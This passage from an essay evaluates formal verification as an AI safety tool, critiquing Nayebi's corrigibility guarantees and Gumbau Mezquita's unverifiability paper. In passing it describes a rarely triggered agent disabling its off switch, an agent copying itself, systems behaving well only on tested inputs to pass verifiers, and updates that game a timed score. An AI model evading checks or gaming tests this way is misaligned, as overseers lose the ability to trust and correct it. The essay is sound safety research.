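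If the verifier looks at only the next *H* steps, the question is decidable, because the verifier can run the agent in the simulated environment for *H* steps with every possible sequence of random events. Nayebi calls this a "decidable island". He also states that when *H* is not too large, a randomised algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

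That claim is too strong. Suppose the environment picks random true-or-false values for the variables of a 3-SAT problem, and the agent disables its off switch if the values meet all the conditions. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so Nayebi's algorithm would solve 3-SAT quickly, which nearly all researchers think is impossible. With 300 variables and one solution, the agent would misbehave on average once in 2^300 runs, and no feasible number of trial runs would be likely to reveal it. A polynomial number of runs can only rule out violations that happen reasonably often.

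Nayebi's general-audience summary of his work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, recommends repeating short checks for as long as the agent runs. This works only if each check looks far enough ahead to include the point of no return. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it is 40 metres from a cliff, a check of the next second finds nothing wrong, but the car can no longer stop in time. Checking further ahead would fix this, and so would a rule against driving too fast for the distance left. The point of no return is much harder to identify for an AI agent that might copy itself to other computers.

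He also proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher goal. For a single step, the guarantee follows almost immediately, because the agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval.

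The theorem for many steps also allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its conditions are very restrictive. The agent discounts the future, so a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* as much as one now. Each safety margin must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and *M* is more than four times that weight, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9.

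An agent like this gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one. Even then, the limit on the probability of failure includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1) for *T* steps, which is more than 400 million for ten steps. The theorem guarantees nothing over ten steps unless the errors are tiny compared with the margins.

A reader of the summary raised a related concern, that strictly ordered goals work only for a short-sighted agent. Nayebi replied that the four safety goals concern only the next step, so they don't require the agent to look ahead. The reader accepted this but said the challenge is getting a real AI to be short-sighted about those goals in the right way. That seems correct, and it is a problem of training rather than computability.

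### From seL4 to 123 libraries

People can try to prove that a monitor or sandbox works because it is usually much simpler than the AI inside it. The best-known precedent is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls what all the others can access. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the proof's length as 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C code. The proof shows that the code meets an exact specification, provided that the hardware and a few other parts work as assumed. Later proofs cover how well the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data.

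With AI, such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced on October 22 that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any crash it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs built from these libraries exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The proofs cover the compiled programs, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.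 In some cases Claude had to fix a bug first, and it didn't find a proof for some other test programs.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 megabytes, but only 10^5,000,000 prompts fit in a context window of a million tokens. The number of inputs therefore doesn't explain why a language model is hard to verify.

The proofs add up to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read all of them or trust Claude, because a small program called the Rocq kernel checked every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had given this kind of checking as a reason to expect language models to be good at writing proofs. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

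People do have to trust the statement that the proof establishes. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published 6.5 million lines of proofs about the code of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. An error in those lines could make the proofs worthless. The proven properties go well beyond not crashing and include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. But cryptographers had already spent decades working out exact definitions of secrecy for the AI to prove.

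None of these proofs comes close to showing that an AI system means well. A document-reading library that is proven never to crash could still drop every second word. One could also prove that the software running a language model never crashes, whatever the model's weights are, but the proof would hold equally for an honest model and a deceptive one.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should say which properties of their software they have verified, instead of calling it "formally verified". Even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, turned out to have bugs. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula. The way an AI assistant treats people seems much more like the seat than the engine.

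### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to go beyond monitors and prove things about what an AI does in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much smarter than people. An untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the proof checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, and building hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof.

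In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described a family of such approaches under the name "guaranteed safe AI". These have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or that it fails with at most some small probability.

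Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the verifier is allowed to reject safe systems. If it finds no proof, the AI doesn't run. The critics mostly object to the other two parts.

A machine's code is enough to prove that it never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug. Proving that it never harms a patient also requires a model of how bodies absorb the drug, how the drug interacts with other medicines and how often hospital records are wrong. If that model is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't show that patients are safe. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are far too complex to model in the detail a proof would require.

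One reply is that the model can use ranges instead of exact values. If the concentration of the drug in a patient's blood is certain to lie between two values, a proof that covers the whole range also covers that patient. This works well when the range is narrow, but if it is wide, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action. A range also doesn't protect against an effect that nobody thought to include in the model.

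The specification is just as difficult. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Wayne likewise writes that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Easier proofs help a lot once someone has stated exactly what to prove, but nobody has an exact statement of "this assistant doesn't manipulate people".

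Proof can also be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes proof among the kinds of evidence for a safety case, along with expert judgement and exercises that explore how a system might fail. The proof has to come with a reason to believe that the verified model matches the real system.

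Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme on guaranteed safe AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. By late 2026 AI had largely removed one practical obstacle, the work of writing proofs, at least for software like the 123 libraries and Signal. These are favourable cases, because a processor's manual describes exactly what each instruction does. Engineers also have good models of power grids and drug pumps, so those are sensible places to try the approach next, whereas an assistant that talks to people would need a model of those people.

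## A complete assessment of one recent impossibility paper

In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita published *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment*, which combines the theorems of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot with complexity theory. It makes three main claims:

- **Fixed systems:** no algorithm can certify the safety of AGI systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time, whether their memory is infinite or finite.
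- **Changing systems:** no algorithm can work out from a system's current safety whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Only a system that has stopped changing, and is therefore narrow rather than general, can have a permanent certificate.
- **Supervised systems:** a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor has the same problem.

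On this view the obstacle is structural, so better engineering will never remove it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that how a particular system behaves is an empirical question, and doesn't claim that every self-modifying system is unsafe.

The paper passes the first check, because it defines its terms exactly enough for the theorems to apply. It defines an AGI as a Turing-complete system that can modify itself, safety as a non-trivial semantic property, and a verifier as an algorithm. For fixed systems with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem then gives the usual result that no verifier is right about all of them, though a developer may still be able to verify a particular one.

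Gumbau Mezquita also remarks that first-order logic does not contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This is true, because the logic itself has rules for words like "not" and "every" but no axioms about numbers. However, Peano arithmetic is a theory written in first-order logic, so Gödel's theorem still applies to a verifier that uses this logic once it has to reason about numbers or programs.

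Pure logic is undecidable too. The seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, joined by "and", form one sentence *R*. "If *R*, then program *a* halts on input *i*" is a sentence of pure logic, and it is true under every interpretation exactly when *a* halts on *i*.

### Safety on every finite structure

The obvious objection to applying Rice's theorem is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita answers it with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which is about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as some computers and the relation "is connected to". Some sentences are true only in infinite structures. For example, "every number has a larger one" is true of the whole numbers but not of any finite set of numbers.

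*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) shows exactly when an algorithm can determine, for every sentence in a language, whether some finite structure makes it true. No algorithm can do this if the language has a symbol for a relation between two objects, but one can if the symbols describe only single objects, as "is red" does.

The usual proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a run of the machine from its start to the step where it halts. Some finite structure makes this sentence true exactly when the machine halts, because a halting run is finite.

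A program can list the sentences true in at least one finite structure by trying the structures one after another, but no program can list exactly the sentences true in *all* finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety "across all possible finite hardware configurations" is undecidable, and that we therefore can't avoid undecidability by appealing to the finiteness of real machines. Gumbau Mezquita directs this argument partly at Melo and colleagues, who proposed building AI systems that always halt.

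But someone who builds one drug pump needs it to be safe on the hardware inside it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether the pump is safe on that hardware is decidable, but objects that the certificate "does not generalise" to other hardware. The builder may not need a certificate that covers other hardware.

Even a builder who wants a guarantee for every memory size may be able to prove one. For example, a pump that caps its doses at 10 milligrams does so regardless of how much memory it has.

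A program that stops when it runs out of memory is safe at every finite memory size exactly when it is safe with unlimited memory. If it would return DELETE with unlimited memory, that run uses only a finite amount, so some finite computer is large enough for it. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore adds nothing here to what Rice's theorem already implies, and neither theorem applies to a computer of one fixed size.

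### How hard the finite case is

Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifying a single finite system is decidable but takes far too long. The argument uses partial fixed-point logic (PFP), which can define a relation by applying a rule repeatedly until nothing changes. On finite structures whose objects come in a fixed order, PFP can express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that alignment specifications need at least this much expressive power, and infers that checking them is PSPACE-hard.

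The paper doesn't prove that specifications need PFP, and many don't. "The system never reaches a bad state" can be expressed in a weaker logic, and a computer can check any property expressed in that logic in time polynomial in the number of states. Checking can still be impractical, because a system with *M* bits of memory can have up to 2^*M* states, but the difficulty then comes from the size of the system rather than the language of the specification.

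Hardness also depends on which inputs vary. Checking a single tiny structure can be PSPACE-hard if the specification can be any sentence. If the system and specification are both fixed, there is only one question, and PSPACE-hardness doesn't imply that this question is hard.

The paper then states that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Some PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in about 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input. If every input is padded with blanks to *n*² characters, the problem is still PSPACE-complete, but solving it takes only about 2^√*N* steps, where *N* is the new length, and this is sub-exponential.

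The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are a less artificial example of sub-exponential methods for a complete problem, in this case an NP-complete one. The paper's claim might still be true. Lance Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that sub-exponential algorithms for all of NP would require a much faster algorithm for 3-SAT, so some problems in NP, and therefore in PSPACE, may well need exponential time, but that would be a further assumption.

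Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to illustrate the difficulty, because chess is finite but has too many positions for a monitor to search. That is a problem for a monitor that has to recognise perfect play, but a monitor that only has to stop a chess program from making illegal moves can check each move against the rules.

### Whether safety survives the next change

The second part of the paper is more original. A transition operator Φ is an algorithm that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns the text of that program's next version. Starting from a program *x*₀, it produces *x*₁ = Φ(*x*₀), *x*₂ = Φ(*x*₁) and so on. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that if two programs compute the same function, their next versions compute the same function as each other.

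Let *P* be the safety property. The theorem has three more conditions:

- A program that runs forever on every input lacks *P*.
- The next version of such a program also lacks *P*.
- At least one program has *P* although its next version lacks it.

According to the theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same status, meaning that both have *P* or both lack it. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Having the same status as Φ(*x*) is a semantic property of *x*, and it is non-trivial because the program that runs forever has it and the program in the last condition doesn't.

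This proof is correct, but the first condition is odd. A program that runs forever never returns DELETE, so the theorem doesn't cover the property "never returns DELETE". This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only one program that has the same status as its next version and one that doesn't.

According to a corollary, no algorithm can determine whether Φ(*x*) is safe, even if *x* is known to be safe. This is the case that matters in practice, but the corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, which also covers programs that are already unsafe. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, *P* is "halts on every input", and each new version gives the old version's answer to input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. No new version has *P*, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right every time. The undecidable question in this example is whether the *current* version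 halts on every input.

The corollary is true for some other operators. Suppose a program is safe if it halts on every input and never returns DELETE. Each new version runs the old one on the same input and then changes the result:

- if the result is a number, it adds 1;
- if the result is GOODBYE, it returns DELETE;
- it returns anything else unchanged.

If the old version is safe, the new one is safe exactly when the old one never returns GOODBYE. Consider a variant of the earlier program that returns GOODBYE, instead of 7, if program *a* halts on input *i* within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. This variant is safe, but its next version is safe only if *a* never halts on *i*. So for this operator, no algorithm can tell for every safe program whether its next version will be safe.

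### Systems that keep changing

According to the rest of the corollary, permanent certification is possible only if a system eventually stops changing, meaning that every later version computes the same function. The operator with GOODBYE meets all of the theorem's conditions and is a counterexample to this claim too.

Version 0 of a program returns 0 on every input, version 1 always returns 1, and version *t* always returns *t*. No two versions compute the same function, so the system never stops changing. But version 0 always returns a number, and if one version always returns a number, the next always returns that number plus 1. This proves that none of the infinitely many versions ever returns DELETE, so all of them are safe.

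A program that counts is not an AGI, but the same kind of proof works for much more capable systems. Suppose a drug pump can rewrite all of its software except the last step, which caps every dose at 10 milligrams. No later version will exceed the cap, whatever algorithm it uses to choose the dose.

Developers have tried something similar with real software. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a self-improving system in which a program exhaustively checked a bounded model to confirm that actions could not bypass the safety controls. The core safety guarantees held at every release while the developers added features. This is evidence about one system and a simplified model of it, but it is the kind of lasting certificate that the corollary rules out.

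Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this in the final part, on containment. If developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, the theorem may no longer apply, though the system would lose "some self-improvement capacity". This position is far more moderate than the paper's conclusion that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

Calling a system narrow because it has stopped changing in this sense is also misleading. An agent can run the same software forever and still learn, if its answers depend on everything it has read so far. A fixed program can even store a self-modifying program as data, run the current version, and replace it with the next. The fixed program then does everything the self-modifying one does, but never changes by the paper's definition.

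### Tests and delays

The third part of the paper covers checks that people use in practice. The paper is right that a new version runs unchecked for a while if it starts before its check is finished. This is worth remembering, and developers can avoid the problem by waiting for the result before running the new version.

According to another theorem, an unsafe system can get past any "faithful bounded" verifier at every stage of its development. The proof uses versions of the system that behave well on the inputs the verifier will test and badly on all others. This works against a verifier that only runs the system on finitely many inputs, chosen in advance, and approves it if it passes. Like Agarwal's second argument, it fails against a verifier that can read the code.

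Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifiers outside this class are no more trustworthy, because they reject systems that behave correctly on every tested input. But such a system may be unsafe on other inputs, so rejecting it can be right. A sound verifier's approvals are trustworthy even if it rejects some safe systems.

The paper's criticism of repeated statistical checks is stronger. Suppose developers approve each new version with 99.9% confidence, and each approved version independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. After 1,000 versions, the chance that at least one was unsafe is 63%.

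*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies how much a developer loses by keeping this total risk low. The more changes there are, the smaller the risk on each has to be, so a classifier that can't fully separate safe changes from unsafe ones has to reject more of the safe ones. In one example with a million steps and at most one expected mistake in total, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a sound verifier accepts about 500,000.

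These numbers depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes resemble each other. The verifier also has to exist, and Scrivens tested one on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters. The verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but its guarantee depended on estimates of how quickly the model's behaviour could change. Without those estimates, the guarantee held only up to 17,408 parameters.

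### Who supervises the supervisor

At the end of the paper's second part, Gumbau Mezquita considers using a second AGI to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks supposedly has blind spots that the system can exploit. A supervisor strong enough to have no blind spots is itself an AGI, so someone has to check whether it will stay reliable as it changes, and nobody has certified the last supervisor, however many there are.

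The proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and that these changes can make it unreliable. A Turing-complete program doesn't have to rewrite itself, so the first assumption wouldn't follow even if Gumbau Mezquita were right that an adequate supervisor has to be Turing-complete. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that write mathematical proofs rewrite their own tools and methods, but they can't change the software that runs them. Only Lean, a separate proof checker, decides whether they have solved a problem.

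A supervisor doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks either, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It can reject any new version that comes without a valid proof of safety, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. George Necula introduced this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents and notes that an accepted proof is equally good no matter how the agent found it. If the agent can't find a proof, it may fail to complete its task, but the safety guarantee still holds.

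This stops the regress, because if the first version is safe and every later version needs a valid safety proof before it runs, then every version that runs is safe. The supervisor doesn't have to predict which changes the system will propose. The supervisor also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because it checks each proof itself instead of assuming that whatever the new version proves is true. People still have to trust the checker, the axioms, the hardware and the specification, and the system must not be able to bypass or rewrite the checker.

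In the part on containment, Gumbau Mezquita correctly says that proof-carrying code blocks some safe actions whose proofs are too complex. But the paper also claims that proof-carrying code solves only the problem of delay, because nothing guarantees in general that the repeated checks are correct. A sound proof checker does guarantee this for every version it accepts. The remaining effect of undecidability is that the checker rejects some safe versions.

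In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar but more careful conclusion. They study an automated gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates to an AI system, and prove that no gate that always finishes can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and that it doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates can't exist.

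They also show that a gate that requires proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every update such a gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list all and only the real improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, a program could do so by adding those to the list of accepted updates. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, an early design with this limitation, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected score.

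A gate also protects only what it measures. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise a system's score on a timed test while reducing the number of tasks it can solve at all. With ten tasks, the first version solves all ten, but too slowly to score on any. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

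This example doesn't depend on self-reference or an infinite machine, so it seems a more practical warning than the theorem about persistence. Developers can catch the decline by occasionally running the tests with a much longer time limit.

"Who supervises the supervisor?" is also still a good question when nobody can write down what to prove, as with "doesn't manipulate people". Developers may then have to rely on another AI's judgement, and they need evidence that its judgement is good. The theorem about supervisors doesn't settle how good that evidence can be, which is an empirical question.

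### The claims and possible repairs

| Claim | What the proof supports | What it does not support | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify a fixed AGI infallibly, completely and quickly | No verifier does this for all programs | That a particular AGI is unverifiable | Name the class of systems that the verifier has to handle |
| Finite hardware doesn't help | No algorithm settles every sentence about all finite structures | That one machine, or one design at every size, has no safety proof | Show that the guarantee builders need is undecidable or too slow to check |
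| Some specifications have no sub-exponential check | No polynomial-time check, if P ≠ PSPACE | That checking takes exponential time | Assume explicitly that some PSPACE problem needs exponential time |
| Nobody can tell whether a safe system will stay safe | No algorithm tells, for all programs, whether the next version has the same status | The same for programs already known to be safe | State it for particular operators, such as the one with GOODBYE |
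| Only systems that stop changing can have a permanent certificate | Nothing, since the counting program is a counterexample | The claim itself | Claim only that no method certifies every changing system that is safe |
| Every adequate supervisor has the same problem | No algorithm certifies all supervisors that modify themselves in disruptive ways | The same for a fixed proof checker | Show that the properties people care about can't be stated or proved |
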